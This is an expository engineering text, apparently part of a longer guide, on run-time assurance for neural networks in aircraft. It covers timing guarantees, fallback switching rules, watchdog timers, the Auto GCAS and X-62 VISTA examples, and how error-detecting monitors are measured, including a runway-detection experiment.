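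On a multicore processor, programs on different cores can also delay each other when they use the same memory. GPU manufacturers also don't publish enough about how their GPUs schedule work. The code in the Jetson test had no branches or variable loops, so the hardware caused all the variation in run time. The first layer's run time varied by about 1%, but the slowest run of the whole network took more than three times as long as the fastest. The researchers couldn't explain this, and they write that nobody can guarantee a worst-case time on Nvidia's GPUs.

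Some researchers propose different hardware. *Real-Time Neural Network Inference on a Custom RISC-V Multicore Vector Processor* (2024) describes cores with their own local memories and a central core that controls access to a shared memory. The compiler fixes the order of all accesses to the shared memory before the program runs, so the cores don't compete for it. According to the paper, existing processors with predictable timing are much slower than GPUs.

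The number format also affects whether a deadline can be guaranteed. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) generated code for a simple 50-megahertz processor built for timing analysis. It warns that floating-point calculations are hard to time, and that without a special library, nobody could guarantee the 100-millisecond deadline in its model racing car.

### Generating code with a known time limit

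ACETONE turns a trained neural network into C code for a single processor core. Another tool, OTAWA, can then estimate the code's worst-case execution time. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) extend ACETONE to several cores, because a large network may miss its deadline on one. They write that aviation is moving to multicore processors but isn't ready for dedicated neural-network hardware.

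Their method treats each layer as a task with a known worst-case time. Before flight, it decides which core runs each layer and when, and no other task may interrupt a layer once it has started. Take an invented network whose first layer needs 10 milliseconds and feeds two independent layers of 30 milliseconds each, followed by a final layer of 10 milliseconds. One core needs 80 milliseconds. With two cores, both can run the first layer, which avoids sending its result from one to the other. They then run the middle layers at the same time. If sending one result across takes 2 milliseconds, the total is

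$$10 + 30 + 2 + 10 = 52 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

The calculation leaves out the delays that the cores cause each other through shared memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues allow for these delays by adding a margin to every worst-case time, without analysing them. In the invented network, a margin of 20% raises the total to 62 milliseconds, and a margin above 56% would make two cores slower than one. The time limit is valid only if the margin is large enough, and an applicant would need separate evidence that it is. The method also can't speed up a network whose layers form a single chain unless the developer first splits some of them into parallel branches.

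### Keeping the same answers on the aircraft's hardware

Making a network faster can change its answers. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Storing numbers with fewer bits saves time but makes the rounding errors larger.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, define four levels at which the version on the aircraft can match the trained network. Each level includes the ones before it:

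- **Level 0** fixes only the mathematical formulas.
- **Level 1** also fixes the number formats and what happens when a result is too large for them.
- **Level 2** also fixes the order of every calculation and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials.
- **Level 3** also fixes how the processor carries out and rounds each calculation, so that the answers are identical bit for bit.

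The helicopter weight estimator described earlier must meet level 3. At lower levels, the developer can set aside part of the permitted error for differences between the two versions. Suppose the landing-distance network may be wrong by at most 150 metres on the test data, and the trained version's largest error is 140 metres. The flight version then meets the requirement if it differs from the trained version by no more than 10 metres on every test input. If the trained version's largest error were already 150 metres, the flight version would have to reproduce its answers exactly.

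Valot and colleagues (2025) report that versions of a network that use lower precision or run on embedded hardware can still meet the original requirements. The comparison covers only the test inputs, and the developer has to repeat it after any change made for speed. After any change to the calculations, the developer also needs a new timing analysis. Cima and colleagues therefore list both execution time and accuracy among the properties to verify on the deployed network.

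### Working back from the deadline

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) requires designers to quantify a delay that includes the time it takes to notice the problem, to select, start and switch to the fallback, and for the fallback to restore safe operation. Appendix X5 illustrates the requirement.

The 2017 edition named the parts of this delay in its main text. The current edition does not, but a marked-up comparison from ASTM (2021) shows the old wording. The *input delay* covers the sensors and the input manager, the *decision delay* covers the monitor and the switch, and a third delay lasts until the fallback begins to act. The sum of these three delays is the *response time*. The *recovery time* is the response time plus the time the aircraft and any human need to complete the recovery.

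For example, a hypothetical drone descends at 10 metres per second and must stay above 20 metres. If its response time is 0.5 seconds, it drops 5 metres before the fallback acts. If it then takes 2 seconds to level off, slowing its descent at a constant rate, it drops another 10 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at a height of at least 35 metres, plus any safety buffer.

The landing-distance alarm works the same way, with time in place of height. The example assumes that the display needs a distance within 250 milliseconds of the moment when the system samples the inputs. Reading the table and delivering its value takes up to 30 milliseconds, so the alarm must come no later than

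$$250 - 30 = 220 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

An invented time budget shows what has to fit before the alarm:

| Step | Longest time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Read and check the inputs | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Run the network | 150 ms | 170 ms |
| Check the output | 20 ms | 190 ms |
| Reserve | 30 ms | 220 ms |
| Read and deliver the table value, if needed | 30 ms | 250 ms |

The timer has to start when the system samples the inputs. If it started when the network did, 20 milliseconds later, the fallback could miss the deadline by 20 milliseconds. The timer must also run until the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise, a prediction could arrive at 215 milliseconds and fail its output check at 235, too late to fall back on the table. If the software checks the timer only every 10 milliseconds, the threshold has to drop to 210 milliseconds.

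The 30 milliseconds for the table must also be a worst-case figure, and delivering an accepted prediction must take no longer than that. If all the times in the budget are correct, the alarm never sounds in normal operation, so an alarm means that something has failed or the timing analysis was wrong.

The 250-millisecond deadline needs a justification. Pai's braking study allowed pilots 3 seconds to react, so the deadline looks strict for a distance that pilots only read. A deadline this short would be easier to defend if the prediction controlled the brakes.

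A second threshold, at 120 milliseconds, can give early warning without rejecting any predictions. If predictions usually take 90 milliseconds, one that takes 130 is unusually slow but still usable, so the system records it and displays the distance as usual. If the rate of these slow predictions rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 after an update to another program, engineers can look for competition over memory before any prediction misses its deadline.

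### Looking up the table value every time

The system could instead look up the table value for every prediction while the network is running. This directly meets F3269-21's requirement that the fallback have an output ready. If delivery accounts for 5 of the 30 milliseconds, the designer could move the alarm from 220 to 245 milliseconds, or leave it at 220 and keep the other 25 milliseconds as a reserve.

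Constant use also reveals a broken fallback early. If the system reads the table only after an alarm, a fault in the table's memory could go unnoticed for months, until the aircraft needs the value. The disadvantage is the extra work, because a lookup on the network's own processor takes processing time from the network and may slow the network's access to memory.

For the landing-distance system, this extra work is small, because the plausibility check already finds the right table cell for every prediction. The check uses the shorter distance in that cell and the fallback uses the longer one, so reading both at the start is the better design. Getting the fallback value only after an alarm makes more sense when it needs a long calculation.

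### Age limits on inputs and outputs

A prediction can meet its deadline and still be out of date if its inputs were old. Each reading therefore needs a timestamp from when the sensor took it, and F3269-21 requires the input manager to report the delay of the data it passes on. The designer can calculate an age limit for each input:

$$\text{age limit} = \frac{\text{allowed error in the distance}}{\text{error per unit of input} \times \text{fastest change of the input}}.$$

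Suppose the landing distance is proportional to the square of the approach speed. If the distance is 1,620 metres at 70 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds about 46 metres. If the speed can change by 1 metre per second every second, and the designer allows 50 metres of error from old data, the speed reading can be at most about 1.1 seconds old. The aircraft's weight changes much more slowly, so the weight reading can be older. If the sensor's clock and the monitor's clock can differ by 20 milliseconds, the designer has to subtract 20 milliseconds from each age limit.

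The display also needs an age limit. The network makes one prediction a second, and each distance arrives within 250 milliseconds of sampling, so a displayed distance is normally no more than 1.25 seconds old. With a limit of 1.3 seconds, the display would remove the distance after one missed update.

However, the hazard assessment requires the display to remove the distance within 1 second of the monitor stopping. If the monitor stops just after delivering a distance that is 100 milliseconds old, the age limit does not remove it until 1.2 seconds later, which is too late. The monitor therefore also has to send a regular signal to show that it is running. If it sends one every 100 milliseconds and the display tolerates two missing signals, the display can react in well under half a second.

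### A timer that does not depend on the network's processor

A *watchdog timer* raises an alarm if the software it monitors does not signal it in time. Like any other monitor, it should not share the network's processor, so the requirement should specify separate hardware with its own clock and power supply.

The timer also can't depend on a start signal from the network's processor, because a failed processor would never send one and no alarm would follow. The timer should raise the alarm whenever a second passes without a result.

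A result can also come too early. If the network needs at least 60 milliseconds for its calculations, a result after 5 milliseconds suggests that the software skipped some of them or sent an old result. The timer can reject any result that arrives before a set minimum time.

Because F3269-21 requires designers to detect failures of the trusted parts, the timer needs its own test. For example, the system could delay one prediction before each flight and confirm that the alarm goes off.

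### When missed deadlines count as a fault

When the alarm sounds, the system should use the table value and discard the late prediction, even if it arrives only 10 milliseconds later. The network must then start its next prediction with new inputs. If the system queued inputs instead and each prediction took 1.1 seconds, the network would fall another 0.1 seconds behind each time. After 10 predictions, the displayed distance would be a second further out of date.

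A single missed deadline doesn't necessarily mean that the network has failed. Suppose a healthy system misses 1 deadline in 100,000. With 600 predictions in each approach, it would miss at least one deadline on about 6 approaches in 1,000. If every miss shut the network down, the function would be lost more often than its limit of 1 approach in 1,000.

The designer could instead declare a fault after three misses in any 10 consecutive predictions. Whatever slows the processor may last several seconds, so the developer has to measure how often misses occur together and can't assume the rate for independent misses, at which a healthy system would almost never reach three. Waiting for the third miss carries little risk because the display shows the table value after each one. It would be riskier to wait for repeated alarms about a wrong value, since that value would stay in use.

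| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The system shall deliver a landing distance within 250 ms of sampling the inputs. | Measure the delay under the heaviest permitted processor load, and again with the network stopped. |
| If the monitor has not accepted a prediction within 220 ms of sampling, the system shall use the table value and discard the prediction. | Delay predictions so that the monitor accepts them just before and just after 220 ms. |
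| The system shall record every prediction that takes longer than 120 ms, and this record shall not affect which distance it displays. | Delay a prediction to 130 ms and check both the record and the display. |
| The system shall reject a prediction if its approach-speed reading is more than 1.1 seconds old. | Supply readings with timestamps just inside and just outside the limit. |
| The timer shall raise the alarm even if the network's processor has stopped. | Cut the processor's power during a replayed approach. |
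| After three missed deadlines in 10 consecutive predictions, the system shall stop using the network and tell the crew. | Insert two misses, then three, in 10 predictions. |

### Whether late answers are more likely to be wrong

Neither set of measurements above shows that late predictions are wrong more often. The Jetson study timed 10 runs and separately compared the network's outputs with those of a reference version on 100 random inputs. The average difference was about one ten-millionth, but the study did not check whether the slower runs were less accurate. The Safety Net study gives only average times.

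A network with a fixed number of calculations does the same work for easy and difficult inputs, so there is also little reason to expect its late predictions to be wrong more often. A hardware fault could both slow the processor and corrupt the answer, but competition for memory only causes a delay. The connection between lateness and error might be stronger in a network designed to stop early on easy inputs, since it would spend longer on difficult ones.

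An applicant should therefore not count latency alarms toward the share of wrong predictions that the monitor catches. In the landing-distance example, the other checks have to meet the limit of 1 missed run in 10,000 on their own.

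## Switching to the fallback and back

In the hypothetical landing-distance system, the checks can give conflicting results for the same prediction. For example, the table check may accept a distance that the trust flag marks as doubtful. Every second, the software must decide from these results whether to use the network's distance or replace it.

### Combining several checks

The simplest rule replaces the prediction with the fallback's output if any check raises an alarm. A majority vote replaces it only if most of the checks do. Suppose three checks each catch 90% of wrong predictions and reject 1% of correct ones, independently of one another. The first rule then catches 99.9% of wrong predictions and rejects about 3% of correct ones, while a majority vote catches 97.2% and rejects about 0.03%.

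| Rule | Wrong predictions caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one check | 99.9% | 3% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Voting makes sense only if the checks look for the same failure. In the landing-distance system, only the comparison of the two weights can detect a plausible but false weight. The table check and the trust flag would both accept the resulting prediction and outvote the comparison. Voting suits sources that measure the same quantity, such as three speed sensors. When checks look for different failures, one alarm should be enough to trigger the fallback, and the designer has to divide the false-alarm allowance among the checks. With four checks and a limit of 1 approach in 1,000, each check could reject correct predictions on about 1 approach in 4,000.

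Alarms that call for different responses also need to be ranked. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe a NASA design for a small uncrewed aircraft with separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. Each monitor attaches a consequence to the manoeuvre it requests, and the software selects the request with the highest consequence. If one monitor requests a climb to clear a hill and another requests a turn to stay inside a boundary, the software selects the climb. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one complex monitor because the simple ones are more robust and easier to verify.

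The landing-distance system needs only a short ranking of what to display. Blanking the display takes priority over showing the table value, which takes priority over showing the network's prediction. A fault in the table's memory would then blank the display even if another alarm would otherwise switch it to the table value.

### One alarm or several in a row

Suppose the trust flag catches 90% of wrong predictions and rejects 1% of correct ones. Over the 600 predictions of one approach, it raises six false alarms on average. If each false alarm switched the display to the fallback, the displayed distance would change unnecessarily about once every 100 seconds.

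The designer can wait for three alarms in a row. If the false alarms are independent, the expected number of false switches falls to about

$$598 \times 0.01^3 \approx 0.0006 \text{ per approach}.$$

Waiting for three alarms in a row delays the switch by at least two seconds, because the third alarm comes two seconds after the first. One missed detection restarts the count, so the chance of switching within the first three wrong predictions is $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$. On average, the third alarm in a row comes at about the fourth wrong prediction.

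Rules that tolerate a gap do better on detection. All these figures assume independence:

| Rule for switching | False switches per approach | Error caught within 3 predictions | Error caught within 5 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single alarm | 6 | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| Two alarms in any 3 predictions | 0.12 | 97% | 99.7% |
| Three alarms in any 5 predictions | 0.004 | 73% | 99% |
| Three alarms in a row | 0.0006 | 73% | 87% |

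Only the last rule meets the limit of 1 approach in 1,000. But it conflicts with another requirement from the hazard assessment, that the monitor accept a prediction from no more than 1 in 10,000 runs of predictions that are too short. Because the rule waits before switching, the first two wrong distances in every run reach the display. A designer who wants to wait must justify this exposure and put a time limit in the requirement, for example, "No more than 1 in 10,000 runs shall leave a distance that is too short on display for over 3 seconds."

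Holding the last accepted distance during the wait doesn't solve the problem, because that distance would be more than 3 seconds old by the time of the switch, and the age limit is 1.3 seconds.

The software should switch to the fallback after a single alarm from either the table check or the weight comparison, since these are the checks that exclude the hazard. It can wait for three alarms from the trust flag, provided the designer claims no credit for the flag during the wait.

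### Why alarms come in clusters

Like the network's errors, false alarms tend to persist from one prediction to the next, because the inputs barely change.

Suppose the trust flag still rejects 1% of correct predictions overall, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of another directly after it. The six false alarms per approach now come in clusters that average 10 alarms, so there are about 0.6 clusters per approach. Of these, $0.9^2 = 81\%$ last for at least three predictions. The expected number of false switches is

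$$0.6 \times 0.81 \approx 0.49 \text{ per approach},$$

about 800 times the figure for independent alarms. Waiting for three alarms removes only a fifth of the false switches.

Clustering also changes the detection rate. In the extreme case, the check flags every prediction in 90% of runs of wrong predictions and none in the other 10%. The three-in-a-row rule then detects 90% of runs within three predictions, compared with 73% if misses are independent. But it never detects the other 10%, however long the error lasts, whereas with independent misses it would detect nearly all runs within a few more seconds.

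A supplier who multiplies single-prediction rates can therefore overstate the benefit of waiting by a factor of hundreds. The developer has to replay whole approaches and count the switches. If the trust flag's alarms clustered as in this example, the flag could not control the switch without exceeding the limit of 1 approach in 1,000, though the recorder could still store its alarms.

### Returning to the network

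*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* distinguishes *unlatched* designs, which can switch frequently between the neural network and the fallback, from *latched* designs, which stay on the fallback until the system meets stated conditions.

An unlatched switch is risky when the monitor is imperfect. If an error persists and the monitor independently misses 10% of wrong predictions, a switch that returns to the network after one accepted prediction will restore a wrong distance after about 10 seconds on average. If the switch requires 10 accepted predictions in a row, the chance that the monitor accepts any given 10 wrong predictions is 1 in 10 billion. With a healthy network and a 1% false-alarm rate, the average wait under this rule is only 10.6 seconds.

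Clustering weakens this protection as well. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed directly by another, 39% of clusters last for at least 10 predictions. Before switching back, the system should therefore also require that the original cause has gone. For example, after a weight disagreement, the two weights must agree again.

Using separate limits for leaving the network and returning to it, known as *hysteresis*, prevents another kind of repeated switching. Suppose the table check rejects predictions below 1,500 metres and the network's output wavers between 1,495 and 1,505. With one limit, the check's result could change every second. If the system returns to the network only when the prediction is at least 1,530 metres, it keeps using the table value.

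Some faults should rule out any return during the flight. A damaged weight in the network's memory doesn't repair itself, and a clean series of predictions says little about the inputs that the damage affects. The following rules use invented limits:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| After a rejection, the system shall use the table value until the monitor has accepted 10 predictions in a row and the cause of the alarm has cleared. | Insert 9 acceptable predictions, then 10, with and without the original fault. |
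| After a rejection by the table check, a prediction shall count towards the 10 only if it exceeds the table limit by at least 30 metres. | Submit predictions 29 and 31 metres above the limit. |
| After the third switch to the table in one approach, the system shall not return to the network before the next flight. | Cause three separate rejections and then remove the fault. |
| A memory fault shall prevent a return before the next flight. | Alter a stored weight, restore it and continue the approach. |

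### Avoiding a jump in the output

A display should change to a longer distance at once, without smoothing. For example, it might have to change from a wrong distance of 1,400 metres to a table value of 1,620 metres when the aircraft needs 1,620 metres. Smoothing this 220-metre jump over 5 seconds would leave the displayed distance more than 10% too short for another 1.3 seconds.

A sudden change in a flight control command can jerk the aircraft. The 2022 hazard analysis describes a filter that would check the network's command against a set of safety constraints and choose the closest command that satisfies them. Far from any limit, the network's command would pass through unchanged.

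Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a simpler calculation that blends two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}.$$

The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a backup manoeuvre now. The quantity $h$ is roughly the smallest safety margin along that path, and $\beta$ sets how late the backup takes over. With $\beta = 1$, the backup has 5% of the control when $h$ is 3, 37% when $h$ is 1, and all of it when $h$ reaches 0.

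They tested this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for trying out experimental flight controls. The paper appeared in 2026, but the five flights took place between 9 and 20 September 2024. The software protected three sets of limits, separately and in combination:

- **G-force.** The permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g. The software simply capped the command.
- **Altitude.** The floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700 feet.
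- **Airspace.** The aircraft had to stay on one side of a boundary. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn away from it.

A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response to commands was more complex than in the simplified model. To fix this, they suggest adding a margin to the command or using a better model.

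Blending did not solve the problem of repeated switching either. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, $\lambda$ fluctuated and the aircraft bobbed gently. A steeper blending function would reduce the bobbing, but it would take more control away from the pilot near the limit. The software also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor.

The tests did not include a learned component. A pilot who keeps giving unsafe commands is a reasonable substitute for a network that does the same, since the blending formula applies to both in the same way. But sensors could measure every quantity the software protected, and the reported tests included no false sensor readings. The tests are therefore evidence that a filter can enforce a limit on a quantity it can measure, which is less than the landing-distance monitor has to do. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy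 Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that by July 2026, the US Air Force and the military research agency DARPA were flight-testing AI-capable F-16s under human supervision.

### A monitor that waits until the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning, takes control when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) treat Auto GCAS as an example of run-time assurance in which a human pilot takes the place of the complex function.

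Auto GCAS's designers worked hard to prevent needless activation because earlier systems had activated needlessly. The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They often warned pilots too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Warnings also couldn't help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

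The designers ranked their goals as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's main purpose, but it ranks last, and the system acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that an intervention is not a nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive".

A stronger pull-up lets the system wait longer before it intervenes, which gives the pilot more time to act first. Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height every second. Ignoring the time to roll and react, it needs about 137 metres of height to level off at 5 g and 273 metres at 3 g, so the system can wait about 1.4 seconds longer if it pulls up at 5 g.

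Engineers also tuned the automatic ground collision avoidance system in flight. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that a 2010 project conducted more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers then reduced the potential for nuisance activations by adjusting the trajectory predictions, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot interface. The final test flight included low flying over canyons and peaks to look for unwarranted pull-ups, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

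*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the system's requirements, which also prohibit it from activating when it would do harm or get in the way, such as during landing or aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a protection level or turn the system off.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided nuisance activations and recovered the aircraft much as the pilots would have. In another study that Hobbs and Li cite, one pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. This is strong evidence that the design works in service, although the number of saves doesn't show how often the system activates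 needlessly.

Only part of this approach works for a landing-distance monitor. Auto GCAS can calculate the last safe moment to act because it uses a terrain map and a prediction of how the aircraft will recover. There is no equivalent moment for a displayed landing distance, because the crew may make a decision based on a wrong distance as soon as they read it.

### Handing over to the pilot

The 2022 hazard analysis covers a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which the neural network flies the wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. The filter corrects the network's commands, and a separate envelope monitor tracks quantities such as airspeed and roll angle. A safety pilot on board watches both, and a selector determines whose commands reach the aircraft.

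The researchers asked what would happen if each signal between these parts were wrong, missing, early or late, and wrote a requirement for each dangerous case.

| Fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| The network sends no command | The filter uses the network's last command in its calculation. If there is none, it assumes a command to maintain the current manoeuvre. |
| The filter receives an unreasonable input | The filter tells the pilot that it has failed. |
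| The filter cannot correct a command because of an error | The filter informs the pilot and sends an error signal to the selector, which switches to the pilot. |
| The filter sends nothing | The selector alerts the pilot and switches to the pilot's commands. |
| The selector has a fault | The selector defaults to the pilot. |
| The envelope monitor has a fault | The monitor informs the pilot and commands a switch to the pilot. |

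Using the network's last command is acceptable here because the filter still checks it. If the filter has failed, the system should not reuse an old command, since it might be a turn towards the other aircraft.

The selector should also switch to the fallback when it receives no signal from the envelope monitor, because a monitor that has stopped completely can't command a switch. The analysis adds a check before anyone turns the filter back on in flight. If the aircraft is already too close to the leader or outside its airspace, the interface has to warn the crew first.

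For almost every fault in the table, the pilot ends up in control. This is reasonable for a daytime test in good weather, with a safety pilot who constantly provides a backup signal. The researchers want two to four redundant paths for that signal. An uncrewed aircraft would need a different fallback, as would a crew that hadn't been following the manoeuvre closely. The researchers describe the requirements as early work and leave designers to set the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms.

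### When the monitor or the fallback fails

Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem that supports it has failed. The pilot then keeps control of the aircraft and can usually fly it safely. Applying the same rule to a neural network would be dangerous, because if the monitor failed, the network would stay in control unchecked. The landing-distance system must therefore remove the network's distance when the monitor fails.

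That works only if something detects the failure. Suppose the monitor silently loses its ability to reject predictions at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. If the system tests it before every one-hour flight, the average chance that it has failed is $5 \times 10^{-6}$. With $10^{-3}$ network errors per hour, the rate of unprotected errors is

$$10^{-3} \times 5 \times 10^{-6} = 5 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per hour},$$

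or 5% of the $10^{-7}$ limit. If the system tests the monitor only every 100 flight hours, the rate is 100 times higher and exceeds the limit fivefold. A regular signal that the monitor is running does not replace this test, because a monitor can keep running while it accepts everything. The test should feed it a prediction that is known to be wrong and confirm that it rejects it.

This multiplication is valid only if the monitor and the network fail independently. If a shared power supply fails, both stop, and the display has to remove the distance because it no longer receives their signals. A shared fault is worse if both keep running and the monitor accepts a wrong prediction, because only a source other than these two, such as a distance that the crew calculate separately, can then expose the error.

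The fallback can be unavailable too, for instance because the table's memory has failed. The software must not respond by restoring the prediction it has just rejected. The plausibility check reads the same table, so losing the table also removes the check, and the display should be blank even if the network seems healthy. If a network steers the aircraft, losing its output may itself be Catastrophic, so the designer needs a second fallback. Hook and Skoog add a second switch for when the system's integrity degrades, so that the safety monitors can still work in an emergency.

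### What the crew is told

In Have Leash, the pilot and engineer can see whether the filter is active, intervening, off or faulty. A wrong status is itself a hazard, because a pilot who doesn't know that control has passed to them may leave nobody flying the aircraft. Auto GCAS must notify the pilot when a recovery begins and ends.

The landing-distance display needs a similar label to show whether the distance comes from the network or the table. For a 61-tonne aircraft, switching to the table changes the displayed distance from a correct 1,524 metres to 1,620 metres. Without the label, the crew might think the runway had become more slippery, and then that it had improved when the display switched back.

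| Situation | Display | Message to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor accepts the prediction | Network's distance | None |
| The monitor rejects the prediction | Table distance, labelled as such | None beyond the label |
| The system has ruled out a return to the network | Table distance, labelled as such | The network is off for this flight |
| The table is unavailable | No distance | Landing distance unavailable |
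| The monitor has stopped or failed its test | No distance | Landing distance unavailable |

The crew sees only a label for a temporary switch because they don't need to act on it. Hobbs and Li warn that explanations can distract an operator or encourage too much trust, so information about which check raised the alarm should go to the recorder, not the crew.

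## Measuring how many wrong outputs the checks catch

The examples of switching rules used a hypothetical check that catches 90% of wrong predictions and rejects 1% of correct ones. When Dario and colleagues tested three monitors together on a network that finds runways in images, the monitors caught 48% of the wrong predictions and rejected 39% of the correct ones.

### Three measures and how to convert them

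Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced the three measures that Dario and colleagues use. If every prediction is either right or wrong, each measure is a share of all the test predictions:

- **Safety gain** ($SG$) is the share that are wrong and that the monitor rejects.
- **Residual hazard** ($RH$) is the share that are wrong and that the monitor accepts.
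- **Availability cost** ($AC$) is the share that are correct and that the monitor rejects.

Safety gain can't exceed the network's own error rate, which is $SG + RH$. A safety gain of 0.09 is excellent for a network that is wrong 10% of the time and poor for one that is wrong half the time. To compare monitors on different networks, developers can convert the measures into rates:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{SG}{SG+RH}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{AC}{1-SG-RH}.$$

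The miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate. The hazard assessment for the invented landing-distance monitor limits the miss rate to 1 in 10,000. A monitor that rejected predictions at random would have equal detection and false-alarm rates, so a useful monitor needs a detection rate well above its false-alarm rate.

The share of accepted predictions that are still wrong shows how much the monitor has helped the software that uses them:

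$$\frac{RH}{1-SG-AC}.$$

In their general form, the measures use scores for safety and for progress with the mission, so a worse error can count for more, such as a predicted landing distance that is 40% too short rather than 11%. The first conversion then gives the share of the hazard removed instead of the share of errors caught.

### Why unusual inputs are the wrong target

Researchers often test a monitor by mixing ordinary images with unusual ones and counting how many unusual ones it rejects. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this count shows how well a monitor catches errors. The study paired each of three public image collections with nine sets of unusual images and ran two networks on every pairing, for a total of 54 tests. Some of the unusual images showed things outside the network's categories. Others had altered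 brightness, blur, coarser pixels, or small changes designed to fool the network.

The researchers first calculated how a perfect detector of unusual images would perform. Its easiest case is images of objects outside the network's categories, because the network is always wrong about those. Even in this case, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests, because the network also got some ordinary images wrong. It missed more in the tests with altered images. A miss rate of 7% is 700 times the limit for the landing-distance monitor.

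The perfect detector also rejected many correct predictions. One network was right on 94% of the original images and on 80% of them at a brightness factor of 2. A monitor that treated all these brighter images as unusual would reject four correct predictions for every wrong one. There is no obvious brightness at which an image becomes unusual, so the test result depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

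Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the scoring method. A box test on the network's internal values caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out when the monitors were scored on detecting unusual images. A supplier's claim that its monitor detects 99% of unusual inputs is therefore poor evidence that the monitor catches errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also scores monitors on how well they catch errors.

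Dario and colleagues' box test leaves out the network's known errors, a technique they took from Guérin and colleagues. In the 2022 tests, leaving out these errors raised the average detection rate from 75% to 77%, but about a third of the rejections were still false alarms.

### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues scored their monitors on the actual errors of YOLOv5-n, a small, fast neural network that draws boxes around objects in images. They took a version already trained on other images and trained it further on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways.

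A predicted box counted as right only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. Most studies require 50%. The whole image counted as wrong if the network missed a runway or predicted an extra box. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, or about 447.

The paper's figures don't quite agree. It also reports that the network found 78.1% of the runways, so with one runway per image, at least 21.9% of the images should count as wrong.

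The three monitors worked in sequence:

1. The operating-condition monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees.
2. The image-statistics monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, the variety of grey levels and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
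3. The internal-value monitor applied a box test to the values in the network's last layer before the output.

The rates below follow from the published measures.

| Monitors | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Accepted images still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
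| Operating conditions and image statistics | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| Operating conditions and internal values | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| Image statistics and internal values | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected about 215 images that the network got wrong and 688 that it got right. This removed 41% of the images but lowered the error rate among the rest only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

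The first two monitors did little better than random rejection. With only 447 wrong images, the gaps of 3 and 2 percentage points between their rejection rates for wrong and correct images could easily be chance. The internal-value monitor did better, rejecting wrong images more than twice as often as correct ones. Adding the operating-condition monitor removed another 17% of all images, but only 20% of those were wrong, which matches the network's overall error rate, so removing images at random would have done as well.

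The safety gain of all three monitors together nearly matches the sum of their separate gains, so Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. The near-match shows that the monitors reject different images, but not that each one is good at finding errors. Three unrelated monitors would produce a similar near-match even if each rejected images at random. With the detection rates in the table, three independent monitors would together catch 51% of errors, close to the measured 48%.

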